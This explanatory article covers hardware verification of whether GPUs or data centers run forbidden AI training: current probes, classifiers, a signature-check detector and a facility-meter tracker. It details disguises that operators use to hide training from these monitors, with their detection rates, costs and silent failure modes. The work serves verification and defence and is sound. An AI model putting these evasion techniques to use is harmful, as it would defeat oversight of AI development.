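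A steady current induces no voltage in the probe. The probe responds to changes between 34 Hz and 30 MHz, so it can't measure the GPU's average draw or directly register a swing that repeats once a second. That slow cycle can still be detected indirectly, because the current also flickers many times a second as the chip moves from one operation to the next, and the flicker is stronger in some parts of an iteration than in others. Measuring the flicker's strength every few milliseconds gives the envelope, a curve that rises and falls with each iteration.

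The probe also doesn't measure all of the GPU's current. Kimpson, who used the same model of probe in a later experiment, notes that the GPU draws some through the slot that connects it to the computer.

Someone also has to guard the probe, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a verifier would need physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a grant page for a follow-up to the telemetry study, budgets $150 for one coil and also budgets for a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors. At that price, coils for 100,000 GPUs would cost $15 million, and the verifier would also have to pay for recorders, installation and protection against tampering.

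### Five seconds at a time

Gargiulo and Kulp attached the probe to a single NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data-center GPU built as a plug-in card. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, using 25 non-AI workloads and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights.

| Work | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 170 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 170 |
| Fine-tuning with gradient accumulation (several batches of data for each weight update) | 170 |
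| Inference | 170 |
| Non-AI work, including idling | 250 |

They reloaded the model for every recording so that leftover effects of an earlier run couldn't help the classifier. For each model, inference used the same batch size as ordinary fine-tuning. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of training, though a real operator would probably choose different settings for the two.

The non-AI workloads were mostly single operations in a loop, such as sorting, copying memory or multiplying matrices. Whole scientific programs, such as the materials simulation LSMS, combine many such operations with pauses and CPU work, and may be harder to distinguish from AI training.

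The classifier was a two-stage random forest, like the one in the telemetry study. It used 30 features, none of which depended on the signal's absolute strength. Twenty-two described the spectrum, mainly the share of the signal in each of 14 frequency bands. The other eight described the envelope, including how regularly it repeated and how much of the time it was quiet.

To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the 17 models into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then rotated the groups. They describe the test models as unseen families, but they seem to have counted three sizes of Qwen3 as separate families. If so, the classifier may sometimes have been trained on one size of Qwen3 and tested on another.

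### Accuracy and sampling rate

The classifier labeled 97% of the recordings correctly and had a macro-F1 of 0.955. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes (training, inference and non-AI work), so each class counts equally however many recordings it has. Because 55% of the recordings were training, a classifier that labeled everything "training" would be 55% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.24 (the average of 0.71 for training and 0 for each of the other two classes).

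Most of the ten million readings per second were unnecessary. At least 98.5% of the signal lay below 20 kHz in inference and in every phase of training, and the phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 readings per second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. Accuracy was lowest (92.1%) at twice that rate, so some of the variation is probably chance.

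At 38,000 readings per second, slightly below the sampling rate of a music CD, a probe would produce about 6.6 gigabytes a day if each reading takes two bytes. At the full rate, it would produce 1.7 terabytes. With thousands of probes, this difference could determine whether continuous recording is practical.

Operators might also accept a slower probe more readily because it could leak less confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have mostly used physical signals like these for attacks, such as recovering a neural network's structure and weights or reconstructing users' text. Nobody has yet shown how slow a probe would have to be to prevent such attacks while still detecting training.

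These results don't carry over to a facility meter that takes ten readings a second. The probe hardly responds to changes slow enough for such a meter to capture, so the classifier relied on faster ones.

### The quiet moment when the weights change

Training stands out most clearly during the optimizer update, when the GPU is mostly moving data. *Demystifying BERT* (2021) found that the optimizer it examined reads about four times as much data as the model contains. Memory speed therefore limits the update, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

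The update appears in the current trace as a short dip in the envelope, where the flicker weakens and more of the remaining flicker is at low frequencies. Average current may not dip as well, and the probe can't measure it.

*A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (Braga, Kemme and colleagues, 2026) reports how long each phase of training took for six language models on a server with four A100s. The forward pass took 29–34% of each iteration and the backward pass 58–65%. The weight update and synchronization between GPUs together took 3–11%, or 30 to 110 milliseconds of a one-second iteration. A probe that takes thousands of readings a second can easily pick out a dip of that length.

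The dip is also a good feature for a verifier because an operator can't leave out the update and still train the model.

### Four kinds of disguise

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, ten for each combination of model and disguise. Each disguise changed how the update ran, slowed the GPU's activity, or mixed inference with either full or LoRA fine-tuning.

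| Kind of work | Trained only on undisguised work | Also trained on the other disguises | Trained on all four disguises, tested on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowed activity | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
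| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The ranges are 95% intervals for the detection rate and reflect the uncertainty of testing only 17 models. For LoRA mixed with inference, the range in the middle column means the true rate for models of this kind could plausibly be from about half to almost nine in ten.

A classifier that had learned from other disguises detected at least 99% of training in every case but this one. LoRA's update took up only about 1% of each five-second recording. The classifier's features summarize the whole recording, so 50 milliseconds of unusual current hardly affect them.

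Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the dip itself. It takes the lowest point of the envelope, averaged over 20 milliseconds, and compares it with the envelope's median:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median)

If the flicker usually measures 10 units and drops to 3.2, the depth is 0.68, which was the typical value for disguised LoRA. The rule changes a label from "inference" to "training" when the depth exceeds a threshold and more than half of the signal during the dip is below 10 kHz. The frequency condition excludes idle GPUs, whose flicker also drops but whose remaining signal is mostly high-frequency noise.

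With this rule, detection rose to at least 98%. That figure is weaker evidence about new disguises than it seems, because although Gargiulo and Kulp hadn't trained the forest on disguised LoRA, they designed the rule specifically to catch it. They didn't test a disguise designed by an operator who knew the rule, and they describe their tests as initial insights rather than a comprehensive evaluation.

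The rule also adds false alarms on recordings that weren't used to set its threshold. The threshold was the lowest that changed none of the labels on undisguised inference and non-AI work, so the rule couldn't add false alarms on those recordings. When the threshold was set on some recordings and tested on others, the rule added 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate of the classifier in the middle column. A day has 17,280 five-second stretches, so a verifier who judged each one separately would get about 430 extra false alarms a day on a GPU that only served models.

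Disguising training slowed it down. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, disguised runs processed 28% to 69% fewer training tokens per second than undisguised full fine-tuning, so an operator would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much GPU time to process the same data. Disguised LoRA runs were 34% to 69% slower than undisguised full fine-tuning. The slowdown would be larger compared with undisguised LoRA, which normally runs much faster than full fine-tuning.

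Gargiulo and Kulp argue that the probe's high speed makes workloads substantially harder to disguise than they are with telemetry, where the classifier detected the most difficult disguise 43% of the time. They may be right, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the probe's figure because it came from a round in which the disguises exploited knowledge of the classifier.

### How typical were the recordings?

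The inference recordings contained no decode, because each model only processed batches of prompts, as in prefill, and never generated an answer. Wang and colleagues note that decode takes up more time than prefill in ordinary serving. Memory speed limits both decode and the optimizer update in training, so a classifier built without examples of decode might misclassify it as training. The recordings also couldn't test Scher and Thiergart's idea that the alternation between prefill and decode might help identify inference.

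The training recordings were favorable in a different way, because every one contained at least one complete optimizer update. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured this by using fewer batches per update when a full cycle would not otherwise have fit into five seconds. Large training jobs can take tens of seconds per iteration. If an iteration takes 20 seconds, only about one in four five-second recordings would contain the update, and the rest would show only the forward and backward passes. Continuous recording would partly solve this problem, since the verifier could wait for the next update.

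Each recording also showed one workload running without a break. GPUs in normal use switch between jobs, load models and wait for requests, and a verifier would have to classify those periods too.

The tests used only one GPU, so it is unknown how well the classifier would work on another unit or another type of chip. Gargiulo and Kulp are encouraged that the telemetry classifier worked on GPU models that weren't in its training data. But that classifier used slower signals, and its training data covered eight other types of GPU.

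Testing a single GPU also leaves out everything that happens between chips. In a large run, each GPU has to wait for the others, which adds pauses that might help a verifier identify the workload. But large runs often divide the optimizer's work among the GPUs, so each one updates only a fraction of the weights. This should make the dip shorter and harder to find.

The H200 NVL has its own power cable, but GPUs in the largest clusters usually share a board, so a probe there might have to measure several GPUs at once. No one has tested the classifier on such a combined signal.

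### Kimpson's trial of the classifiers

In November 2026, Kimpson tested the published method on new recordings, including some of decode. He downloaded all 1,610 of Gargiulo and Kulp's traces and followed their procedure to train one classifier on undisguised work only and another on both undisguised work and the four disguises. He then applied both to current traces he had recorded from an H200 NVL running a small language model (168 million weights). The table gives the share of five-second windows that each classifier labeled as training.

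| Kimpson's recordings | Trained only on undisguised work | Also trained on disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training and inference sharing the GPU, 25% training | 100% | 100% |
| The same, 50% training | 0% | 100% |
| The same, 75% training | 100% | 100% |

Both classifiers correctly left every decode window unflagged, although they had learned from no decode examples. Prefill was the only kind of inference they had learned from, yet the classifier trained on disguises flagged every prefill window as training. The other classifier flagged very few prefill windows but completely missed one of the three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference. The amount of training in that run can't explain the miss, because the same classifier detected a run with only half as much training.

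Learning from disguised training runs probably moved the classifier's boundary too far into inference. In two of the four disguises, most of the trace can be real inference, yet the correct label is "training". A classifier that learns from such examples may treat inference-like current as a sign of training. An operator that runs prefill on separate GPUs would then get an almost constant alarm on all of those GPUs.

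Both classifiers differed from the original. Kimpson sampled 200,000 readings per second and used 25 features instead of 30, and his versions were 91% accurate on the original data instead of 97%. His recorder also lacked a filter to remove frequencies too high for the sampling rate, which could have distorted some features. His model was less than one-twentieth the size of the smallest in the original study, and the prefill result comes from one run of about 15 minutes. He also tested the forests without the added rule for detecting dips.

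A further experiment makes it less likely that the equipment alone caused the earlier failure. Kimpson made 300 new recordings following the original design, using the same GPU and probe as in his other recordings, and trained a classifier on them. Its macro-F1 was 0.933 on the kind of work it was trained on. But with an alarm threshold set on separate recordings of decode and idling, it flagged all of the prefill and detected only 0.6% of the shared run that the other classifier had missed.

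High accuracy on held-out models therefore didn't predict how well the method would classify a different operator's inference. Gargiulo and Kulp varied the model but kept the software and settings similar, while a real operator could change all three. A verifier could add recordings of that operator's own prefill and decode to the training data. Kimpson went further and built a detector that learns only from permitted work.

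## Checking a GPU's current against its declared work

Kimpson's detector checks whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared, so it doesn't need a description of what training looks like. The idea comes from Scher and Thiergart, who compared two ways for one country to monitor another's chips.

To build a classifier, the verifier records the current its own chips draw during permitted and prohibited work, labels the recordings and trains a program to tell them apart. The classifier then has to work on the other country's chips, which may run different models and software or have a different design. The operator can also run any code it likes, and to evade the classifier it only has to produce readings that don't look like AI training.

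With a signature check, the verifier records permitted work on the operator's own chips. Inspectors get temporary access to the code to confirm what is running while they take measurements. Afterwards they rely on sensor readings alone, returning to the code only if the readings stop matching or the operator introduces a new kind of workload. To disguise other work, the operator then has to make it resemble specific permitted work, which leaves far fewer options. Scher and Thiergart thought this would cover a large fraction of AI chips, because most inference would probably involve a small number of popular models.

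Temporary access is also less intrusive than permanent access. A model should draw current in much the same way whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity, so the operator could show inspectors harmless requests and keep sensitive ones private. The inspectors would still see valuable code. Scher and Thiergart suggested that the inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limited communication with their home country.

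### How the detector learns permitted work

Kimpson used an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual data points. He gave it five-second windows of declared work, each summarized by 25 features of the current. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, the software library he used, each tree picks a feature at random and splits the windows at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It then keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. Isolating an unusual window takes far fewer splits than isolating one in a dense cluster.

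Suppose one feature lies between 10 and 12 in every window except one, where it is 20. A random split between 10 and 20 has an 80% chance of landing between 12 and 20, which isolates the unusual window immediately.

To judge a new window, the forest sends it down all 500 trees and averages the number of splits it passes through. The score is

s = 2^(−h / c)

where h is that average and c is the number of splits to expect for a random sample of the same size. With the library's default samples of 256 windows, c is about 10.2. A window that passes through 10.2 splits therefore scores 0.5, and one that passes through only 6.9 scores 0.63. The higher the score, the less the window resembles declared work.

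Kimpson set the detector's threshold using separate recordings, because a forest tends to give lower anomaly scores to the windows it was trained on than to new ones. He took one decode run and one idle run, 340 windows in total, and chose 0.629, the score that only 5% of them exceeded. If later declared work behaved the same way, the detector would flag about one window in 20.

In continuous monitoring, a new five-second window starts every second, and an alarm begins when at least three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. It ends after five consecutive windows below the threshold. Neighboring windows share four seconds of data, so three in a row above the threshold are weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be.

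### Results from one GPU

Kimpson tested the signature check on 23.4 hours of current recorded from one H200 NVL running a small language model, the same data used for the published classifiers. These recordings were long enough to test how the detector would perform as a continuous monitor, unlike the separate five-second recordings in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*.

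The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. Kimpson also recorded ordinary training, non-AI programs and five kinds of disguised training. Some disguises changed the timing or power of the work, and others made training share the GPU with inference. He reserved one day's recordings for the final test and compared the signature check with a classifier that had learned from labeled examples of training on the same GPU.

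| Test-day recording | Signature check | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 188 episodes of training hidden in serving | All detected | All detected |
| Serving (decode only), 0.475 hours | No alarms | 3 alarms |
| Idling, 8.35 hours | 1 alarm | No alarms |
| Undeclared non-AI work, 0.95 hours | In alarm 99.8% of the time | No alarms |

The hidden episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the signature check had a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already active at the start, probably because the previous episode had only just ended. Kimpson counted these as detections after checking that the detector flagged few of the windows between episodes.

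All these episodes used the same general kind of disguise, alternating training with inference. The evidence for the other kinds comes from earlier recordings that Kimpson had set aside for development, in which the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for each kind. None of the disguises adapted to the detector, and the tests left out LoRA mixed with inference, which had been the hardest to detect in the earlier classifier studies.

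The classifier detected hidden training nearly as well as the signature check. It matched the check on the test-day episodes, and in the development recordings it fell behind only on the kind of disguise that varied the timing of training. In its worst run with that disguise, it flagged 76% of the windows. The signature check's main advantage is that it needed no examples of training, whereas the classifier had learned from examples of both ordinary and disguised training. The classifier had also learned from declared work on the GPU it was monitoring, unlike the published classifiers that failed on some of Kimpson's recordings.

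### How many false alarms to expect

One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work sounds low, but the GPU was idle for all but 28.5 minutes of that time. The absence of alarms during such a short period of serving says little about the long-run rate. If alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in E hours is

P(no alarms) = e^(−λE)

Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper bound, λ = 3.0 / E. For a test of 0.475 hours, the bound is 6.3 alarms per hour, or about 150 a day from a GPU that only serves a model. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

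A verifier would need 72 hours of serving without an alarm to establish a rate below one per GPU per day. A rate below that limit could still mean nearly 100,000 alarms a day at a site with 100,000 GPUs. Lowering the limit to ten a day across the site would take about 30,000 GPU-days without an alarm, such as a month of recordings from 1,000 GPUs. A large operator could collect that much data, but the verifier would have to be sure that none of those GPUs was training.

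The scores of permitted and prohibited work were also close together. Windows of declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training, disguised training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only because of the first window in each decode run. But when Kimpson repeatedly resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold varied between 0.545 and 0.641. The top of that range is only 0.017 below the lowest score of the best-disguised run.

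Idling affected the threshold more than serving did because the idle windows had higher scores. The unfiltered recorder may partly explain those scores. In the weak current of an idle GPU, frequencies above the recorder's range could have contributed up to 13 times as much variation as the signal Kimpson meant to measure. A different recorder might therefore produce a different threshold.

A real operator would declare many more workloads, on models of many sizes. One forest handled decode, prefill and idling together, so the verifier may not need a separate detector for each workload. But each added workload widens the range of current that counts as normal, which could make hidden training harder to detect. Kimpson didn't test how quickly this happens.

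### Loud and silent failures

The reference consists of the recordings of declared work, including those used to set the threshold. Kimpson altered the reference to see how the check would fail, and found that some failures are obvious to the verifier while others leave no sign.

If the reference lacks a declared workload, the monitor raises false alarms even when the operator is honest. For example, the operator might declare decode, prefill and idling while the inspectors record only decode. In Kimpson's test of that case, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. When only prefill was missing from the reference, the detector flagged every prefill window. Such a monitor is useless until someone repairs the reference, but the verifier can tell from the alarms that something is wrong.

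The monitor can fail silently, missing hidden training without raising more alarms on declared work. This can happen if the operator manages to train while the inspectors are recording the reference data. The detector then learns to accept training as permitted work, or the threshold rises too high to catch it. Kimpson found that a small share of training in the reference data could be enough to cause this, although the share needed depended on the kind of training.

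An honest mistake can have the same effect. Kimpson fitted one forest to decode alone but left idling in the recordings that set the threshold. The forest gave idling such high anomaly scores that the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also raised no alarms on serving or idling, so it was slightly better than the working monitor when judged only by alarms on declared work.

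### Protecting the reference recordings

The verifier therefore has to control how the recordings are made, even though the operator controls the GPU. Inspectors must watch the recordings being made and be confident that the GPU is running the code they reviewed. Scher and Thiergart didn't know how much access this would take. Kimpson's experiments didn't address the problem, because he made the reference recordings himself and had no reason to corrupt them.

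The recordings should also cover several days. Small references that Kimpson built from about four minutes of decode on one day flagged an average of 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. The full reference, which included decode from three days, flagged only 5 of 850 windows across all five decode runs, each the first window in its run. Five days is still a short test for a monitor that might have to operate for years while software changes and hardware ages.

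Regular tests with known training can reveal a silent failure. The working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training, while the one with the faulty threshold flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the fault. Ordinary training is not enough to expose subtler faults. With one contaminated reference, the detector missed a disguised run completely but still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. Tests therefore need to use training that resembles permitted work as closely as hidden training might. This means the verifier still has to anticipate disguises to test the monitor, although the monitor doesn't learn from them.

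Keeping old readings would allow them to be checked again later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building verification into AI chips, suggests updating a classifier periodically and rerunning it on past logs. The risk of being caught years later could deter operators from cheating. Similarly, if the reference for a signature check turns out to be faulty, it should be possible to correct the reference and rerun the check on stored readings. At Kimpson's sampling rate, the raw current takes up about 35 gigabytes per GPU per day, while 25 features per second take up less than 10 megabytes a day.

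### What an alarm means

An alarm from the signature check means the current didn't look like declared work. The cause might be a forbidden training run, a scientific simulation or a new version of the serving software, and a higher score doesn't make training more likely. The detector also flagged every window of a run that calculated weight updates and then discarded them, so an alarm can't prove that anyone trained a model.

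Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines an anomaly as an unusual condition that "might result from diversion". One of its examples is an unreported change in a facility's operating conditions, which is similar to an undeclared workload on a GPU. Inspectors follow up on an anomaly because it may have an innocent explanation.

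The number of follow-ups has to stay manageable. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability at about 1% when it tests whether nuclear material is missing. That rate would be far too high for a monitor that judges a new window every second (86,400 a day for each GPU), unless the alarm rule removed nearly all the false flags.

Following up an alarm may also require information that the operator wants to protect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a developer might refuse to reveal its real workload even to clear up a false alarm. An agreement would have to specify in advance what inspectors may see. Nuclear safeguards offer some precedents. At certain uranium enrichment plants, IAEA inspectors can enter the centrifuge area at short notice under rules that protect sensitive technical information. Operators of some nuclear facilities send regular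 reports to a secure electronic mailbox, which inspectors can check on surprise visits. If AI operators filed their declarations in the same way, they couldn't invent a matching workload after an alarm.

The choice between a classifier and a signature check also resembles one in proposals for verifying nuclear warheads. Yan and Glaser describe two approaches in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. An attribute test checks for general properties, such as more than 2 kg of plutonium, much as a classifier looks for general signs of training. A template test compares the radiation from a warhead with a recording from a reference warhead of the same type. Experts generally consider templates harder to cheat, but inspectors must first establish that the reference warhead is genuine.

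One solution is to choose the reference warhead at random from those deployed on missiles, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. A verifier of AI work could similarly choose GPUs and recording times at random while the GPUs are serving real customers. This would make a recording harder to stage, but the verifier would still need to confirm that no training was running during it. GPU workloads also change more often than warhead designs, so the verifier would have to keep taking new reference recordings.

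### Whether the method suits agent experimentation

Yan and Glaser report broad agreement that templates suit inspections of many items of the same type, while attributes suit items of different types that share some features. By the same reasoning, a signature check should suit thousands of GPUs serving a few models. It seems poorly suited to experiments run by agents, because the work keeps changing. The agents in Athanor started almost five jobs an hour. Inspectors couldn't record a reference for every new kind of job before it ran, and without one the monitor might raise alarms much of the time.

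A broad reference built from past experiments might reduce the alarms. But many agent experiments are small training runs, so the reference would have to include training. Kimpson's results with contaminated references suggest that the detector would then miss hidden training too. A GPU's current may also look much the same in a small permitted run as in a large forbidden one, because the two differ in how many GPUs they use and for how long.

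Kimpson recognizes that anomalies are hard to detect when permitted behavior is open-ended. He proposes requiring operators to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload is an anomaly by definition. For agents, this could mean automatically logging each job's code and data and letting the verifier re-run a sample of the jobs. Scher and Thiergart describe re-running parts of declared workloads in a data center that both sides trust, but this requires access to the code, which the signature check was meant to minimize.

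Another option is to use the signature check only for serving and to run experiments only on GPUs with restricted network connections. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. In their example, based on Llama 3.1 405B, a group needs about 85 kilobytes per second to receive prompts but 131 gigabytes per second to exchange gradients with other groups. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which they estimate would make a large training run about 100 times slower even if better methods cut its communication needs by a factor of 10,000.

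Agents could still train small models within a group. Scher and Thiergart warn that the limit might not slow development much if most of the computation in training went to generating data with a finished model, since the groups could do that work separately. Generating text already takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning.

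## Finding a training run with a meter on the whole facility

A probe on every GPU is expensive to install and guard. One meter on a site's power supply would be much simpler, but it records only the combined power of every machine in the building, at perhaps ten readings a second. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether such a meter could reveal a large training run at a site whose operator has declared only inference. Their detector looks for a pattern in the power readings that repeats with each training iteration.

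Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large data center, so they simulated every power trace in their detection tests. The training traces come from the load model that Ko and Zhu published in 2025. That model leaves out inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model for it. Their detection rates apply to real sites only to the extent that these two models match how real sites draw power.

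### The simulated data center

Ko and Zhu designed their model to study oscillations on the grid. In it, power falls by about 30% during the communication phase of each iteration, and the length of an iteration varies randomly by about 10%. One large training run shares the site with smaller training runs and fine-tuning jobs, each with its own cadence, and the three kinds of work split the power 90:5:5. Ko and Zhu call this ratio an educated estimate, based on the growth of language models and discussions with data center developers.

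They couldn't compare the model with measurements of a whole site either, because companies keep those private. The model's output resembled published power traces, and researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta said it matched their own experience. Such limited checking is normal. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, almost all simulation studies of data center oscillations use load profiles that are synthetic or derived from computer telemetry.

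The inference model has less support because Kimpson and colleagues chose the size of its power fluctuations without checking them against measured traces. The model starts with constant power at half the peak, then adds random noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz for decode and short pulses for prefill. The noise grows and shrinks over several seconds as the mix of requests changes.

The simulated inference is deliberately noisy. Its typical fluctuation from decode is 40% of peak power, whereas power in Microsoft's inference clusters changed by at most 9% of capacity within two seconds. This noise makes the simulated training run harder to find, but the model also assumes that ordinary serving has no regular rhythm, which makes the run much easier to find.

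Each test compared five-minute traces from two versions of the same site. Both had four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background. The dominant job was training in one version and inference in the other.

### Why the cadence wanders

Random differences between iterations widen a spectral line without moving its center, but longer-lasting delays shift the center too. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025), based on five months of records from real training jobs, describes how slow workers delay an entire job because the others have to synchronize with them. Kimpson and colleagues cite reports that overheating GPUs, overloaded CPUs and congested networks can slow training by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A 30% drop in speed would move a line at 1 Hz to 0.7 Hz.

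They added this drift to Ko and Zhu's model. At each iteration, the cadence takes a small random step and moves 2% of the way back toward its usual value, so a deviation typically lasts about 50 iterations. "Drift of 0.1 Hz" means the cadence has a standard deviation of 0.1 Hz around that value. They tested drift of up to 1.5 Hz. The delays they cite would normally cause far less drift than that within a few minutes, but an operator might create that much on purpose.

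Tests for a fixed frequency work poorly when the frequency drifts. The better of the two tested, a matched filter, computes spectra from 51-second stretches, averages them and compares the highest peak with the median. Stretches this long can separate frequencies only 0.02 Hz apart, so a steady frequency produces a distinct peak. If the frequency drifts during the recording, its energy spreads over many frequencies and the peak shrinks. The other test needs an even steadier rhythm. The ordinary 10% variation between iterations made it fail, and it never detected more than 3% of runs.

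### Following a moving line

Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a Viterbi tracker, a method that other researchers had applied to sonar and to the search for gravitational waves. It follows a line as its frequency changes:

1. **Compute short spectra.** The tracker cuts the trace into 16-second frames, with a new frame starting every 8 seconds, so five minutes gives 36 frames. Each spectrum has steps, or bins, of 1/16 = 0.0625 Hz. The tracker searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, which covers 23 bins.
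2. **Measure the contrast.** It divides the power S(k, j) in bin k of frame j by the median power of all the bins in that frame and takes the natural logarithm: L(k, j) = ln(S(k, j) / medianⱼ). A bin with 20 times the median power gets a contrast of 3.0, and a bin at the median gets 0. Because each frame has its own median, a change in the site's overall power doesn't look like a line.
3. **Find the best path.** A path picks one bin in each frame. It gains the contrast of every bin it visits and loses one point for each bin it moves up or down between frames.

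The final score is the total for the best path divided by the number of frames N:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ], with λ = 1

The first sum covers all the frames, and the second covers all the moves between consecutive frames. Suppose a training line with a contrast of 3.0 moves up by one bin. Following it adds 3.0 to the path's score and subtracts 1, so the best path follows the line. In random noise, the strongest of 23 bins typically has about five times the median power, a contrast of 1.7, but the strongest bin in the next frame is about eight bins away on average. Moving there would subtract far more from the score than it adds.

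For every bin in a frame, the tracker keeps only the best path that ends there, then extends those 23 paths to the next frame. This takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons for a five-minute trace, which has about 10⁴⁹ possible paths.

The tracker always finds some best path, even when no training is running, so the verifier needs a threshold. In one example trace of inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 for a 1% false-alarm rate.

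### Detection with an honest schedule

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tracker detected every training run with drift of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% of those with 0.8 Hz of drift and 96% of those with 1.5 Hz. The matched filter detected 98% of runs with no drift, but 59% of those with 0.1 Hz of drift and 23% of those with 0.4 Hz.

Kimpson and colleagues also estimated how well the best possible test could do. They compared each trace with the average spectra of both versions of the site, which a real verifier wouldn't know. This test detected every run at every level of drift. The tracker, which assumes only that the line moves slowly, was therefore within four percentage points of this limit.

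These rates come from 200 simulated traces with the large run and 200 without it. Two of the traces without it caused false alarms. With so few traces, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%, even if the simulation were perfect.

### What the meter has to record

A meter that averages its readings weakens the cadence. An average over τ seconds multiplies the amplitude of a wave with frequency f by the same factor as a ramp in the load lasting τ seconds:

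|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

At 1 Hz, a half-second average covers half a cycle. The formula gives sin(π/2) / (π/2) = 2/π, so 64% of the signal remains. A one-second average removes it completely.

| Averaging time | Signal left at 0.5 Hz | At 1 Hz | At 1.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 99.6% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.25 s | 97% | 90% | 78% |
| 0.5 s | 90% | 64% | 30% |
| 1 s | 64% | 0% | 21% |

The tracker still detected 94% of runs with half-second averages but only 32% with one-second averages. The runs it still found were probably mostly slow ones, whose signal survives averaging better.

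The meter must also take readings often enough. Detection stayed close to 100% at 20, 10, 5 and 2 readings a second but fell to 33% at one reading a second. Two readings a second can correctly show frequencies only up to 1 Hz, and half the simulated range is above that. Those faster cycles appear at the wrong frequency (1.3 Hz looks like 0.7 Hz), but the tracker can still detect them because it only needs a line somewhere in its band. Meters that filter out frequencies too high for their sampling rate would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

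The minimum is therefore two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The proposed meters, which take ten readings a second, easily meet this if they don't average for too long. Meta's rack logs don't meet it, because they record a one-second average every few seconds. Ordinary commercial meters don't either, because of what they store. According to Parshall (2026), *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, they sample current and voltage thousands of times a second, but add the results to a running energy total that they usually log only every 15 minutes. Some newer models can calculate power every second or faster, but the networks that connect them to the utility can't carry that much data from every meter.

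The site's own electrical equipment can also weaken the signal. In simulations, detection fell by at most two percentage points when the equipment removed half of any swing near the cadence, but it fell to between 45% and 63% when the equipment removed 90% to 100% of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz. The simulations did not include batteries large enough to flatten the load completely, which could remove the signal altogether.

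### Disguises and what they cost

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification. They tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, 46 settings in all, and the tracker detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of them. They tested the strongest disguise, a second form of uneven work, separately.

| General kind of disguise | Most hidden from the fixed-frequency tests | Most hidden from the tracker | Measured cost |
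|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pauses | 88% | 24% | 159% more time |
| A cadence that drifts on purpose | 71% | 3% | 356% more time |
| Uneven work per iteration | 88% | 55% | No lost time, but 267% more training |
| Uneven work, second form | Not reported | 73% | 93% more training |
| Moving the cadence within the band, changing the shape of the swing, or mixing in other jobs | Varies | None | Mostly not measured |

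The percentages are shares of five-minute windows. Uneven work is the most troubling kind because it hides most windows without slowing the chips. Its cost is that the model learns less from each example. Kimpson and colleagues explain this with a formula from earlier research on batch size, the number of examples that go into one weight update. An update based on a batch of size B makes a fraction

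B / (B + B_noise)

of the progress that an update based on unlimited data would make. B_noise depends on the model and on how much its gradients vary between examples. Dividing by B gives the progress per example, 1 / (B + B_noise), which falls as the batch grows. It is half as large at B = 3 × B_noise as at B = B_noise. Some updates in a disguised run use very large batches, so the operator needs more data to reach the same result.

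To measure the overhead, the team trained a language model with 30 million weights on one A100. With the strongest disguise, the model needed 93% more training to reach the same error, or 81% more after the team adjusted the training settings for it. For the other form of uneven work, the formula predicted an overhead of 163% but the measured overhead was 267%, so the formula is imprecise. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and nobody has measured the overhead at that scale.

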